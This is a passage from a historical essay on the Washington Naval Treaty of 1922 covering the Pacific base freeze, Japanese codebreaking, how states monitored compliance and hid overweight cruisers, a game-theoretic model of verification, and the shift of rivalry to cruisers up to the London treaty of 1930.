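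Congress probably would not have paid for that race. After the treaty, it did not pay for enough of the ships that the treaty left uncapped. The historian John Ferris estimates that the real ratio of British, American and Japanese naval strength slipped from 5:5:3 almost to 5:4:3 (Ferris (2015), in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*). Britain and Japan may therefore have overrated the danger. But in 1921 they had to consider fifteen ships already on the slips or afloat, and finishing a ship that is 80 per cent complete costs much less than starting one.

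### The Pacific bases and the *Mutsu*

Katō needed a concession in return for accepting 60 per cent. On 1 December 1921 he privately suggested to Balfour that the powers stop fortifying their Pacific islands, and the next day he put the idea to Hughes. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* records the minutes of that second meeting, which an American official read out in 1936, when Britain wanted to renew the clause. Katō still believed that Japan was entitled to 70 per cent. He asked Balfour and Hughes how he could justify 60 to his own people, who were alarmed whenever they read of new American fortifications in the Pacific. He offered to leave Formosa (now Taiwan) and several other islands as they were if the United States added nothing to its defences and bases at Guam, in the Philippines and in Hawaii.

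Hughes doubted that Americans would give up the right to fortify their own territory. He first suggested that either country could build fortifications after giving notice, but that the other could then cancel the whole naval agreement. He later agreed to consider a freeze on fortifications if Japan accepted both the American naval plan and the Four-Power Treaty.

The freeze became Article XIX of the treaty, which barred the United States, Britain and Japan from building new fortifications or naval bases in specified areas, improving naval repair and supply facilities there, or strengthening coastal defences. Salmond described its purpose as preserving the "effective distance" between the three powers, since a base halfway across an ocean lets a fleet operate closer to its enemy.

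Katō got only part of what he asked for. The article covered Guam, the Philippines and the Aleutian Islands but exempted Hawaii. It also covered Hong Kong and most other British possessions east of 110 degrees longitude, with exceptions for Australia and New Zealand. Singapore lies at about 104 degrees, so Britain could still build a major base there.

In *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (Teaching American History, 1922), an American naval critic argued that this clause mattered far more than the ratio. He called the dispute over 60 and 70 per cent "a cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real aim. Guam lay 3,300 miles beyond Hawaii, he wrote, and Manila 1,500 miles beyond Guam. Without a base in the Far East, a fleet of any size would be powerless more than about 2,000 miles west of Hawaii. He estimated that Japan could take Guam and most of the Philippines within a fortnight,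 and that the Americans would need about three years to win back a base.

He was probably right about the geography. The diplomatic historian Arthur Tiedemann, whom Arms Control Wonk quotes, also concluded that the treaty made American operations in the western Pacific extremely difficult and gave Japan control of East Asian waters. Asada agrees that Katō Tomosaburō cared more about the bases than the exact ratio. But the idea that the quarrel over the ratio was only a trick does not fit Katō Kanji's secret telegram or the navy's private insistence that 70 per cent was mandatory.

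Hughes gave up less than it might seem when he agreed not to build major bases at Guam and in the Philippines. He believed that Congress would never pay for them in peacetime, and Japan was offering a real concession in return. The later American record supports his view. At a meeting in 1936, Admiral Standley observed that the United States had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them, and General Embick said that the army considered them indefensible.

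The battleship *Mutsu* was the other obstacle. Hughes's plan listed it for scrapping as an unfinished ship. Katō replied that it had already steamed 500 miles under its own power and had entered service two days before their meeting. Scrapping it would also have been very unpopular in Japan. The American naval critic wrote that public subscriptions had largely paid for the ship.

Japan kept the *Mutsu* and gave up the *Settsu*, an older ship of 20,800 tons. The extra American and British ships described earlier restored the balance, but allowing them meant abandoning Hughes's plan to stop all construction at once.

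### Japan's telegrams

American officials were reading Japan's diplomatic messages throughout the talks. Herbert Yardley ran a codebreaking office, known as the "Black Chamber", for the State Department and the army. According to the U.S. Army, his staff deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months. The Army also gives the usual view that Hughes therefore knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept, which put him in a powerful position.

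Ferris agrees that the telegrams helped the Americans push Japan down from 70 per cent to 60, but he thinks the same ratio might have emerged without them, because Britain and the United States both demanded it and had strong bargaining positions. The *New York Times* had guessed Japan's limit without the telegrams. Yardley's office also learned almost nothing important about Britain, whose best codes it could not read.

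Britain had the better codebreakers but saw less of this traffic. Tokyo's key instructions went to Washington over Pacific and transcontinental cables that the British could not tap. They also could not learn much about Hughes's plans, because he was negotiating at home and had no need to cable them.

Asada's account strengthens the case that the codebreaking changed little. If Katō had decided to accept 60 per cent on hearing Hughes's speech, the codebreaking did not change his mind. It may have reduced what the United States conceded in return, because a negotiator who knows that the other side will give way can refuse further concessions with more confidence. For instance, the United States kept Hawaii out of the freeze, but no evidence connects that to Yardley's work.

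### France and Italy

Hughes dealt with France and Italy last. He told the French ambassador that the war had put France in a different position from the three countries that could go on building warships, and that nothing could be done until those three had agreed. The French government worried that the three would settle on a principle that would count against France.

By the time Hughes turned to France, he could offer it good terms. In a message to Aristide Briand, the prime minister, he calculated that France would have only 102,000 tons if it cut its modern battleships in the same proportion as the United States, or 136,000 if its older ships counted as well. He offered 175,000, slightly more than France's modern battleships then totalled, without asking it to scrap anything. He wrote that France would be worse off without an agreement, because the British and American navies would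 soon reach a million tons each, about six times the French total.

Briand accepted the figure for battleships, which he called attacking ships. He refused similar cuts in light cruisers, torpedo boats and submarines, which he considered defensive. Hughes's opening plan would have limited these ships too, allowing the United States and Britain each 90,000 tons of submarines and 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers, and Japan three-fifths of those amounts.

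To try to save the submarine limit, Hughes suggested that the Americans and British reduce their submarine fleets while France, Italy and Japan kept what they had. Britain accepted, but the French cabinet would go no lower than 90,000 tons of submarines and 330,000 tons of other auxiliary ships. France would have had a third of the American battleship tonnage but as much submarine tonnage as Hughes had first proposed for the United States.

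Britain wanted to ban submarines altogether. Its delegates said that as long as other countries had them, Britain could not accept a limit on the ships it used to hunt them. They pointed out that Germany had kept only nine or ten submarines at a time near the British coast during the war, and that Britain had needed at least 3,000 vessels to deal with them. So France's refusal to limit submarines also left the totals of cruisers and destroyers uncapped.

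Italy had less to complain about, since it won a fleet equal to that of France, its Mediterranean rival, and like France it scrapped nothing. The American naval critic thought that equality on paper even gave Italy an advantage, because it could concentrate its ships more easily than France, whose Atlantic and Mediterranean coasts are separated by Spain and Portugal.

### Would the cuts have happened anyway?

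Costlow, a former Pentagon official, argues that arms control usually ratifies decisions that governments have already made. He points out that in 1919 the British government told its armed forces to plan as if there would be no great war for ten years, and then cut the navy's budget severely. Congress also wanted to save money. Japan planned to build a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, but when Katō heard of the American invitation, he said there was "no chance of building an eight-eight fleet" and that he wanted to scrap the plan when he could.

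The claim holds for the old ships, which made up about 43 per cent of the tonnage in Hughes's plan. Some American naval authorities had wanted for years to get rid of most of their country's old battleships, because the ships made the fleet less efficient. Britain had already scrapped some of the ships that Hughes counted as its contribution.

Even without the treaty, Japan might not have completed much of its programme. It had not begun gathering material for eight of the cancelled ships, and Katō himself doubted that the country could build them. But Japanese yards were building two battleships and two battlecruisers, and the government was still paying for them. Japan might have finished some of these and given up the rest.

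Britain's four new ships are harder to judge. The Spectator's *The Washington Conference* noted at the time that Britain had spent money on them but had not laid them down. Ministers had asked Parliament for that money only months earlier, despite the slump. They might have cancelled the ships to save money, but it seems unlikely they would have while the Americans kept building.

The fifteen American ships are the strongest evidence against Costlow's claim, because the government had already paid for much of the work. Under the treaty it finished two as battleships, turned two into carriers and abandoned the other eleven. Harding had not decided to abandon any of them before the conference, and according to Lodge he felt "very strongly" about building the six battlecruisers. Congress might later have cut off funding, but Borah's resolution asked only for an agreement with Britain and Japan.

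In 1921 each of the three governments was willing to stop building if the others stopped too. Hughes told the conference that no power should have to make these sacrifices alone, and none of the three had offered to. Costlow is right that the treaty could not have created this willingness, which came from budgets and voters. But because it depended on what rivals did, none of the governments had yet decided to stop, and American shipyards were still at work in November 1921.

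## How did each power know whether the others were complying?

The treaty created no inspectors and no body to enforce its limits. Each power had to report its new capital ships and aircraft carriers to the other four. Each also checked the others through naval attachés (officers posted to embassies), newspapers, published budgets, shipyard visits and codebreaking. Political scientists call this unilateral monitoring, since it does not rely on the other side's cooperation. These methods were good enough for counting ships, but often not for estimating their tonnage. Japan and Italy both built cruisers that were roughly 10 to 17 per cent over the 10,000-ton limit. American naval intelligence still listed the Japanese ones at 10,000 tons in October 1942, ten months after Japan and the United States went to war.

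### What the powers had to report

The treaty required a power that was replacing a capital ship or carrier to tell each of the others "promptly":

- the name of the old ship
- the date on which its government authorised the new one
- the date on which the yard laid the keel
- the planned standard displacement, with the ship's length, beam and mean draught (how deep the hull sits in the water)
- the date of completion, with the displacement and dimensions of the finished ship.

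If a power's shipyards built a warship for a country outside the treaty, that power had to report the contract date, the keel-laying date, and the ship's displacement and dimensions.

The dimensions gave the other navies a rough check on the declared tonnage. Thirty-five cubic feet of sea water weigh one long ton, so with measurements in feet:

displacement = length × beam × draught × c ÷ 35

Here c is the share of the surrounding box that the underwater hull fills, which a naval architect could estimate from the type of ship. Foreign experts would notice if a government declared a hull that was much too big for its tonnage. But a government that lied about the weight could also lie about the draught, and no other power had the right to measure the ship.

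The reporting duty did not cover a power's own cruisers, even though the treaty limited their size and guns. The London treaty of 1930 required similar reports for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but by then the Japanese cruisers that broke the limit were already in service or close to it.

A government that suspected cheating could complain through its diplomats or call for a conference. The treaty set no penalties, and the earliest a power could end it by giving notice was 31 December 1936. The main deterrent to cheating was the risk that the others would start building again.

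### What the attachés could see

The American Office of Naval Intelligence had a staff of 42 in 1920, down from more than 300 in 1918, according to Munson's *ONI and the Washington Naval Conference of 1921-1922*. It found about 95 per cent of the information it wanted in Japanese publications that anyone could buy. Its attachés in Tokyo read the newspapers and the Japanese navy's professional journals, questioned travellers and foreign technicians, and traded information with French and Chinese intelligence. Some Japanese acquaintances also told them useful things out of friendship or after drinking too much.

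Japan's naval budget was an especially valuable source of intelligence. *Blinded by the Rising Sun* (Pyke, 2016), a thesis on American intelligence about Japan between the wars, finds that the budgets put before the Japanese parliament were almost always truthful. The 1924 budget, for instance, listed 7.7 million yen for turning the unfinished capital ships *Akagi* and *Kaga* into carriers. In 1937 the Americans drew up a list of the whole Japanese fleet from budgets alone, and it was almost entirely correct. The only ships the navy is known to have hidden in a budget were the *Yamato*-class battleships, which it started after the limits had lapsed.

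Attachés also visited the yards. The Japanese yard at Sasebo, which specialised in smaller warships, received American officers several times in the 1920s. In December 1923 its commander was friendly and spoke freely. An ordnance expert told the visitors that cruisers and destroyers carried at least one spare torpedo for every tube, and the attaché wondered whether such frankness was a trick. A visit in 1925 was short, and the hosts refused to show the submarines under construction. In 1927 the Americans saw every ship on the slips and noted the number and rough size of the dry docks. In 1930 a worker discussed the propellers of a new destroyer, and the attaché checked the worker's account by looking at them. The yard gave no open tours after 1931.

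The treaty made counting much easier. Before the conference, Munson writes, the Office of Naval Intelligence admitted that it could not tell how many ships Japan was building. After 1922, the office had a list of the capital ships Japan could keep, and Japan could lay down no new ones during the building holiday. An attaché who saw a battleship's keel on a slip during the holiday would have known it was a violation without estimating its tonnage.

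Tonnage was harder to determine. Munson reports that the office often could not get exact figures for Japanese ships because the navy ministry made deceptive statements about them. The office suspected the deception but could not tell how large it was.

American naval intelligence knew even less about how the ships would perform and how Japan meant to use them. In 1923 the American attaché saw the *Yūbari*, a small cruiser whose designer was trying to fit the guns, torpedoes and speed of a larger cruiser into a ship with 57 per cent of the displacement. The budget described it only as an experiment, and the attaché guessed that it laid mines and that its odd shape made it harder for an enemy to find the range. American naval intelligence didn't acknowledge Japan's 24-inch torpedoes until April 1943, when they had been in service for about twenty years. The British did no better, and in 1935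 their attaché in Tokyo admitted that he knew nothing about the efficiency of the Japanese fleet's weapons.

Prejudice explains some of these mistakes. Munson quotes an assessment that blamed inefficiency in the Japanese fleet on "a lack of mechanical genius". Pyke puts more weight on Japanese secrecy and the American habit of assuming that other navies would design ships as the US Navy did.

These gaps mattered in the battles of 1942, but most had nothing to do with compliance. The treaty did not limit torpedoes, speed or tactics, so an attaché could be wrong about all three and still tell whether Japan was complying.

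The rebuilding of old battleships was an exception, because the treaty capped the added weight at 3,000 tons per ship. According to Pyke, the Americans tracked most of the changes to Japan's battleships but underestimated the resulting displacements by several thousand tons. With errors that large, they could not have known whether Japan was staying within the limit.

### Cruisers over the limit

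The table compares official and actual standard displacements, including those of two American carriers whose case was different.

| Ships | Official figure (tons) | Actual figure (tons) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's four *Myōkō*-class cruisers | 10,000 | 10,980 | 10% |
| Italy's four *Zara*-class cruisers | 10,000 | 11,326 to 11,712 | 13–17% |
| The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* | 33,000 | 36,000 | 9% |

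The original design of the *Myōkō* class complied with the treaty. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the Japanese navy approved a plan for 10,000 tons on 23 August 1923, six days after the treaty took effect. The designer, Hiraga Yuzuru, had persuaded the naval staff to leave out torpedo tubes because he thought that torpedoes stored inside the hull, above the engines, would be as dangerous to the ship as to the enemy.

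According to Navypedia, the naval staff insisted on twelve 24-inch torpedo tubes and two more anti-aircraft guns before building began. The designers calculated that these would add about 500 tons, but the finished ships were 980 tons over.

So about half of the excess came from a decision that predictably added weight. The rest seems to have come from ships turning out heavier than planned, which was common in Japanese yards. The *Yūbari* was 419 tons overweight, or nearly 14 per cent, even though no treaty limit gave the navy a reason to understate its size. The later *Mogami* cruisers had the same problem, but worse. Pyke adds that every navy in the treaty found it hard to build a good cruiser within 10,000 tons.

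Italy's violation was more clearly deliberate. Its two earlier *Trento*-class cruisers were only a few hundred tons over the 10,000-ton limit. For the *Zara* class, the navy wanted side armour 150 millimetres thick. The designers saved weight by lowering part of the hull, leaving out the torpedo tubes and using lighter machinery, but the ships still came to between 11,326 and 11,712 tons, according to Wikipedia's *Zara-class cruiser*. Italy declared them at 10,000. Pyke says Italy knowingly broke the limit to get the most powerful ships it could.

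The *Myōkō* class also shows how little an observer could learn about a ship's weight from a visit. In 1929 the American attaché saw one of the four ships, the *Haguro*, at Sasebo, from close enough to correct mistakes in the American drawings of the class. Yet the Division of Naval Intelligence's *Nachi Class* (1942), a recognition sheet that used another ship's name for the class, put the displacement at 10,000 tons. It also listed eight 21-inch torpedo tubes and a speed of 33 knots, although the ships originally had twelve 24-inch tubes and a design speed of 35.5 knots.

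### The American carriers

The *Lexington* and *Saratoga* had the largest excess in tons. The American navy justified the excess by reading the rebuilding allowance generously, and acknowledged it in a note to the official figure.

The United States gained from this, because counting the ships at 36,000 tons each would have left 6,000 tons less of the American allowance for other carriers and put each ship over the limit for a single carrier.

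Still, a foreign government could read the American note, compare it with the treaty and object to the reasoning. Italy's declaration was harder to challenge because it gave a false figure for the ships' weight, and other governments first had to find out the true one.

### How much extra weight could a navy hide?

This was difficult because an excess of 980 tons would make a *Myōkō*-class ship sit roughly 14 inches deeper. The American sheet of 1942 gives the class a length of 656 feet and a beam of a little over 62 feet. If the hull at the waterline fills about 70 per cent of that rectangle, each additional inch of draught means about 68 more tons.

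Fuel makes a bigger difference than that. A cruiser of this size would float about three feet lower with 2,500 tons of oil on board than with empty tanks, so an attaché on the quay could not tell an overweight ship from one that had just refuelled. To find out, he would have had to measure the hull in dry dock or know exactly what was on board, and both would have required the owner's help.

The record suggests that a navy could hide 10 per cent excess tonnage on a cruiser, and perhaps somewhat more, for many years. An entire extra cruiser would have been much harder to hide, and an extra battleship almost impossible while the yards were open to visitors. In a 1932 memorandum, the British Admiralty similarly saw no need for inspections to establish the number of ships or the size of their guns, and believed that a "large excess would be readily detected" in tonnage too. *Why Arms Control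 Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes the memorandum and concludes that the powers regarded small violations as marginal.

The Admiralty was too confident about guns, since Japan later concealed the calibre of the *Yamato*'s guns for most of the Second World War. Small violations could also have mattered more than the Admiralty assumed. Japan accepted a ratio of 60 per cent, and the 70 per cent that its navy wanted would have required 16.7 per cent more tonnage. The heaviest *Zara* exceeded its limit by slightly more than that. Nine new battleships, each about 5,800 tons over the limit, would have given Japan the ratio that it failed to get at Washington.

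Because of the building holiday, Japan laid down no battleships while the treaty was in force. Nobody found out whether it could have hidden that much, which would have been the hardest test of the tonnage limit.

### When is spying enough?

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman use the naval treaties as evidence for a general theory of why states so rarely agree to limit arms, even when both sides would save money. They argue that fear of secret cheating cannot be the whole reason, because a state could prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect it.

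But inspectors who came to a naval base to count guns might also learn how much ammunition it had and how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Enough access to prove compliance may also reveal weaknesses that a rival can exploit. A state can avoid the trade-off only if its rivals can already see enough from outside to verify compliance.

Their model has two states. State A watches, and state B may try to arm in secret. Under a deal, A gives B better terms in their other disputes, and B agrees not to arm. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends. A deal without inspections is possible if, and only if:

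δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The symbols mean the following.

- δ (delta) is how much B values a benefit in the next period compared with the same benefit now.
- λ (lambda) is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period.
- τ (tau) is the chance that A's own intelligence detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- k is what one period of trying costs B.
- S is the surplus, the total that the two states would lose if the deal ended and they went back to arming or fighting.
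- W is what B can expect in the future once it has the new weapons.
- V is what B can expect if the deal ends and it does not have them.

The left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating for one period, since the deal ends if B's attempt succeeds or A detects it. The right side is B's expected gain from new weapons, minus the cost of the attempt.

Coe and Vaynman prove the condition in an appendix to the article. Suppose that, from the next period on, the deal is worth D to B. If B complies, it can look forward to δD. If it cheats, it pays k and has a chance λ of getting W. Otherwise, A either detects the attempt, which leaves B with V, or misses it, which leaves B with D. B will therefore comply if:

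δD ≥ −k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)(τV + (1 − τ)D)]

Moving all the D terms to the left and then subtracting δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]V from both sides gives the condition above, with D − V in place of S. The largest reward A can offer without losing from the deal is the whole surplus, so the largest possible value of D − V is S.

Some invented numbers show how the condition works. Let one unit be the value of everything the two states dispute in a single period, and let δ be 0.95, λ 0.1, k 0.2, S 3 and W − V 15. These figures suit a case like that of 1921, in which the alternative to a deal is an open arms race. The condition becomes:

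0.285 + 2.565τ ≥ 1.225

The deal holds only if τ, A's chance in each period of detecting an unfinished attempt, is at least about 0.37. If B kept trying against a rival with exactly that chance, it would still succeed before A noticed about 23 per cent of the time, but the deal would survive because B had more to lose than to gain.

The result depends heavily on how fast B can arm. The table changes only λ.

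| Chance of success per period (λ) | Average time to succeed | Detection chance needed (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 periods | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 10 periods | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 5 periods | 0.91 |

If a period lasts four months, the middle row means an average of a little over three years, about the time it took to build a battleship. An attaché who visited yards and read budgets surely had a better than 37 per cent chance of discovering a battleship within any four months. In 1921 a British official wrote that the Admiralty would soon hear about the construction of a battleship or a submarine. French and American officials also thought capital ships hard to hide. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance, because warships are large and do not look like anything civilian, a difference that also matters for AI.

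The model fits overweight ships less well. It assumes that everyone learns immediately when B's attempt succeeds, since B will want to use its new strength in bargaining. But Italy and Japan kept quiet about their extra tons. The extra weight also cost them fairly little, because they were building the ships anyway. The condition therefore helps explain why nobody built a forbidden battleship, but it does little to explain the overweight *Zara* and *Myōkō* classes.

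### Why the powers did not want inspectors

Governments in the 1920s knew how arms inspections worked. The Treaty of Versailles had limited Germany's forces, and Allied officers supervised its disarmament on site. Coe and Vaynman cite British and French papers in which officials on both sides considered this supervision effective.

The great powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces between the wars, but never agreed on any. Outside observers could not easily tell a legal force from an illegal one. British officials pointed out in 1921 that every German man of military age was a potential soldier. They also noted that conscription would let France fill its air force with skilled mechanics in an emergency. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. In the model's terms, λ was high and τ was low, so a deal would have required inspections.

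Britain opposed inspections because it did not want others to see how weak it was. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. The following year the navy's civilian head spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers worried about France as well as about possible enemies. Under the Locarno treaty of 1925 Britain had promised to help defend France against a German attack, and French inspectors might have concluded that the promise was worthless. American officials similarly feared that Japanese inspectors might learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

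These papers are good evidence that the trade-off influenced governments, because officials were writing for one another and had little reason to invent an embarrassing motive. They do not prove that better monitoring would have produced a deal. France wanted to stay stronger than Germany, and Germany would not have accepted that forever, even with complete inspections.

Coe and Vaynman's Cold War cases are a better test, because the means of monitoring changed while the rivals stayed the same. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a freeze of nuclear forces in 1964 but succeeded in the similar SALT I talks a few years later, when both sides had satellites that could count missile silos. In the 1980s the two sides wanted to ban medium-range missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could lose track of. The United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but then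 realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty allowed more limited inspections. At one Soviet missile factory, the Americans could use a sensor that identified banned missiles without revealing the technical details of the others.

The naval treaties fit the theory less neatly than Coe and Vaynman suggest. They write that the treaties had no provision for cooperative monitoring, but their own definition of cooperation includes voluntary reports, and the Washington treaty required reports. The visits to Sasebo also depended on Japan's permission. When the American attaché returned in 1936, he had to protest to the commander before he could enter some of the workshops, and he learned almost nothing. Some of the monitoring that made the treaty work was therefore cooperative, although no clause required Japan to open its yards.

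The theory is also better at explaining why the powers limited navies but not armies than why they capped battleships but not cruisers in 1922. The Admiralty official who expected to hear of a new battleship expected to hear of a new submarine too. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan capped their cruisers, destroyers and submarines, again without inspectors. The quarrel between Britain and France over submarines had been the main obstacle to such caps at Washington.

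## Where did the competition go once battleships were capped?

Most of the competition moved to cruisers. The Washington treaty limited a cruiser's size and guns but not the number a navy could own, and by 1923 British, American and Japanese admirals all wanted the largest allowed, 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. Japan also put money and training into submarines, torpedoes and night fighting. Japan's naval budget still fell by about half in the 1920s, while Britain's spending on new ships rose from a low level. In 1930 the London treaty capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well. Japanese designers then turned to light cruisers that could later take heavier guns, warships small enough to escape the limits, and land-based bombers.

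### Why the conference left cruisers uncapped

Britain had wanted no limits on its cruisers from the start, though its stated reason for refusing limits on cruisers and destroyers was France's demand for 90,000 tons of submarines. At the conference's second public session, Balfour said that countries with far-flung empires needed cruisers to defend their trade routes. He suggested that these ships, though of no value in the line of battle, were invaluable for scouting and escorting merchant ships, according to a press report in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers.

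Japan also objected to a revised proposal that would have left it about 31,500 tons of submarines, though it had been ready to accept the 54,000 tons in Hughes's first plan, according to another report at the National Library of New Zealand. On 24 December 1921 Britain refused any limit on auxiliary ships. The delegates then began to consider a treaty for capital ships and carriers alone, according to a history of carriers on the Federation of American Scientists website. Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, argues that the United States could have settled the quarrel only by guaranteeing France's security, which it refused to do.

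Hughes fell back on limiting the size of each ship. He proposed a maximum of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns for auxiliary ships, and Katō Tomosaburō accepted it for Japan.

### How the maximum became the standard

Before 1922 cruisers normally displaced 6,000 to 7,500 tons, and British and American ones usually carried 6-inch guns. The new limit was just above the largest recent British design, the *Hawkins* class, which had 7.5-inch guns and displaced 9,750 tons. Britain had designed these ships to make long searches for German raiders, and they impressed American officers in London during the war. In 1920 an American admiral proposed ten 10,000-ton cruisers to the General Board, the committee of senior officers that advised on ship design, and in 1921 the board recommended a similar programme. Hughes took his limit from the board, so the American navy had chosen the size before the treaty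 made it the maximum.

Since the treaty set no total for cruisers, a navy that built smaller ones saved only money and risked having them meet bigger ships. According to Fanning, the General Board's studies found real advantages in the 6-inch gun. Its 100-pound shell could be loaded by hand, so it fired faster and scored more hits. The 8-inch gun's 250-pound shell had to be loaded by machinery, but it did more damage and was slightly more accurate beyond 8,000 yards. The board chose the 8-inch gun because it wanted each ship to be as strong as possible and could not imagine Congress paying for many small cruisers.

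The designers then found that 10,000 tons was too little for everything the admirals wanted. The Americans asked for a range of 10,000 miles and a speed of 35 knots as well as the guns, which left little weight for armour. In Britain, the admiral in charge of warship design thought in 1926 that the new *Kent* and *London* classes carried too much gun and too little protection. The guns could not fire shells at full velocity for more than a few rounds, and the navy's director of gunnery development half-heartedly suggested giving up the 8-inch gun. But Britain could not safely do that while its rivals kept theirs.

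In 1923 the British naval staff recommended building seventeen of these treaty cruisers. The U.S. Navy's General Board responded by requesting sixteen, and Japan started on four. Politicians cut some of these requests. Ramsay MacDonald's Labour government reduced a British order from eight ships to five in 1924. Congress authorised eight in December of that year but at first paid for only two, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

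The table gives two measures of what followed. Walsh (1944), in *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944*, counted the warships of all types that each power had laid down and paid for by January 1929, excluding American river gunboats. The last column covers only heavy cruisers, but for the whole treaty period.

| Power | New warships, 1922 to January 1929 | Heavy cruisers laid down, 1922–1936 |
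|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 18 |
| Britain | 74 | 15, including two for Australia |
| Japan | 125 | 12 |
| France | 119 | 7 |
| Italy | 82 | 7 |

Walsh was a senator who wanted a bigger navy, and he counted a small submarine the same as a cruiser. Britain led by weight, laying down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. That total probably includes the two battleships the treaty let Britain build. The Americans also had many destroyers left over from the war, so they had less need of new ones.

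### Japan's plan for a night battle

Japan's planners tried to make up for the 60 per cent ratio with ships and methods outside the treaty's caps. Costlow quotes the historian Asada, who judged that Japan led the world in heavy cruiser design in these years and that its navy meant the ships as "substitutes" for battleships. Japan was building cruisers to attack a line of battle, though Balfour had thought them useless in one.

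Before the Second World War, Japan's plan had three stages, according to NavWeaps. Submarines and raiding ships would wear down the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific. Then a force of four fast battleships, seventeen heavy cruisers and many destroyers would attack at night with torpedoes. The main fleets would fight at dawn, by which time Japan hoped the American fleet would be much weaker.

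The night attack was to begin with eleven groups of ships firing 130 torpedoes from about 20,000 metres. The planners expected twenty hits on ten American capital ships, a rate of about 15 per cent. The cruisers would then break through the American screen, even if they were destroyed doing so, so that destroyers could fire again from as little as 2,000 metres. Another 280 torpedoes would open the battle at dawn.

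Such attacks needed constant practice in the dark, which was dangerous. The cruiser *Jintsū* rammed and sank the destroyer *Warabi* during a night exercise in August 1927.

The two fleets never fought this battle, but Japanese ships fired many torpedoes in smaller ones. Their average hit rate in 21 surface actions between 1942 and 1944 was 6.7 per cent, according to NavWeaps. That figure gives a skirmish with four torpedoes the same weight as the Battle of the Java Sea, where the Japanese fired about 164. Dividing all the hits by all the torpedoes gives about 6 per cent. At that rate the opening salvo would have scored eight hits instead of twenty.

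Japanese torpedoes hit far less often at long range. At the Java Sea, where the Japanese fired from far away, fewer than 2 per cent hit, compared with about 13 per cent in the close night actions off Savo Island and Tassafaronga. Most targets in these battles were cruisers and destroyers, which turn more quickly than battleships, so the planned attack on battleships might have done somewhat better. But its first salvo was to be fired from long range, where torpedoes were least accurate. Japan's substitutes were dangerous, but they probably could not have done what the plan required.

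### Carriers from cancelled hulls

The United States converted two capital ships, the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, into carriers, and other navies did the same. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, choosing the *Kaga* after the 1923 earthquake wrecked the ship it had first planned to use. Britain converted two lightly armoured battlecruisers it already had, and France finished an incomplete battleship as a carrier.

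Carriers had their own cap, so these conversions did not evade the treaty's limits. They let a navy recover part of the money it had spent on a cancelled ship and get a much larger carrier than it would probably have ordered from scratch. *Naval Arms Control 1921* argues, however, that the limits on carriers affected their design by restricting experiments with them.

Japan also used the treaty's exemption for small carriers. In 1929 it laid down the *Ryūjō*, which its designers meant to keep below 10,000 tons. The London treaty ended the exemption the following year, while the ship was still under construction.

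The United States did not use all of the 135,000 tons of carriers the treaty allowed it. Ten years after the treaty, Walsh counted only two American carriers. In the 1920s the size of the carrier fleet depended more on budgets than on the cap.

Navies could also spend money within the rules by rebuilding old battleships. After four American battleships broke down on manoeuvres in 1924, Congress paid for improvements to the older ones, and the navy secretary wanted to convert the remaining coal-burners to oil. Japan went further and rebuilt its four *Kongō*-class battlecruisers as the fast battleships that were to support the cruisers in the night attack.

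### The failure at Geneva

President Calvin Coolidge invited the naval powers to Geneva in 1927 to extend the battleship ratio to the other types of ship. Britain, Japan and the United States all wanted to save money, but the British and Americans wanted different kinds of cruiser.

Britain wanted seventy cruisers and a limit on their size. It had trade routes all over the world to guard, and a ship can guard only one place at a time. The Americans had few bases in the Pacific and needed ships that could cross it without refuelling, so they preferred fewer, larger cruisers with 8-inch guns.

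A common tonnage total for cruisers could not satisfy both Britain and the United States. Suppose Britain's seventy cruisers had averaged 6,000 tons, for a total of 420,000. With the same total, the United States could have built 42 ships of 10,000 tons, each much stronger than any British one. Britain would then have needed bigger ships too, and either fewer of them or a higher total. Both governments had accepted equal tonnage for battleships because their navies wanted those ships for the same purpose, which made equal tonnage close enough to equal strength.

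The diplomacy was also poor. Before the talks, the American admiral Hilary Jones threatened Japan with an arms race backed by his country's "unlimited wealth" if it did not accept 60 per cent in auxiliary ships. The senior American diplomat later lost his temper with the British in public. Winston Churchill, then in charge of Britain's finances, dismissed the quarrel as one over "silly little cruisers". According to the U.S. Naval Institute, no president or prime minister had committed his prestige to the conference's success, so none stepped in to save it.

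In 1928 Britain and France agreed on a formula that would have limited cruisers with guns above 6 inches but not those with smaller guns. The formula suited British needs but restricted the type of cruiser the Americans wanted, and the United States rejected it. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, places the lowest point in Anglo-American relations in this period.

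### The London treaty of 1930

The stock market crash of October 1929 made all three governments more eager to save money. MacDonald, who was prime minister again, led the British delegation, and President Herbert Hoover sent his secretary of state.

The negotiators dealt with the cruiser problem by splitting cruisers into two groups with separate caps. Heavy cruisers had guns above 6.1 inches and light cruisers had smaller ones. The table gives the treaty's limits for the end of 1936, taken from the text at NavWeaps. The last column compares Japan's tonnage with the American figure.

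| Type | United States (tons) | British Commonwealth (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
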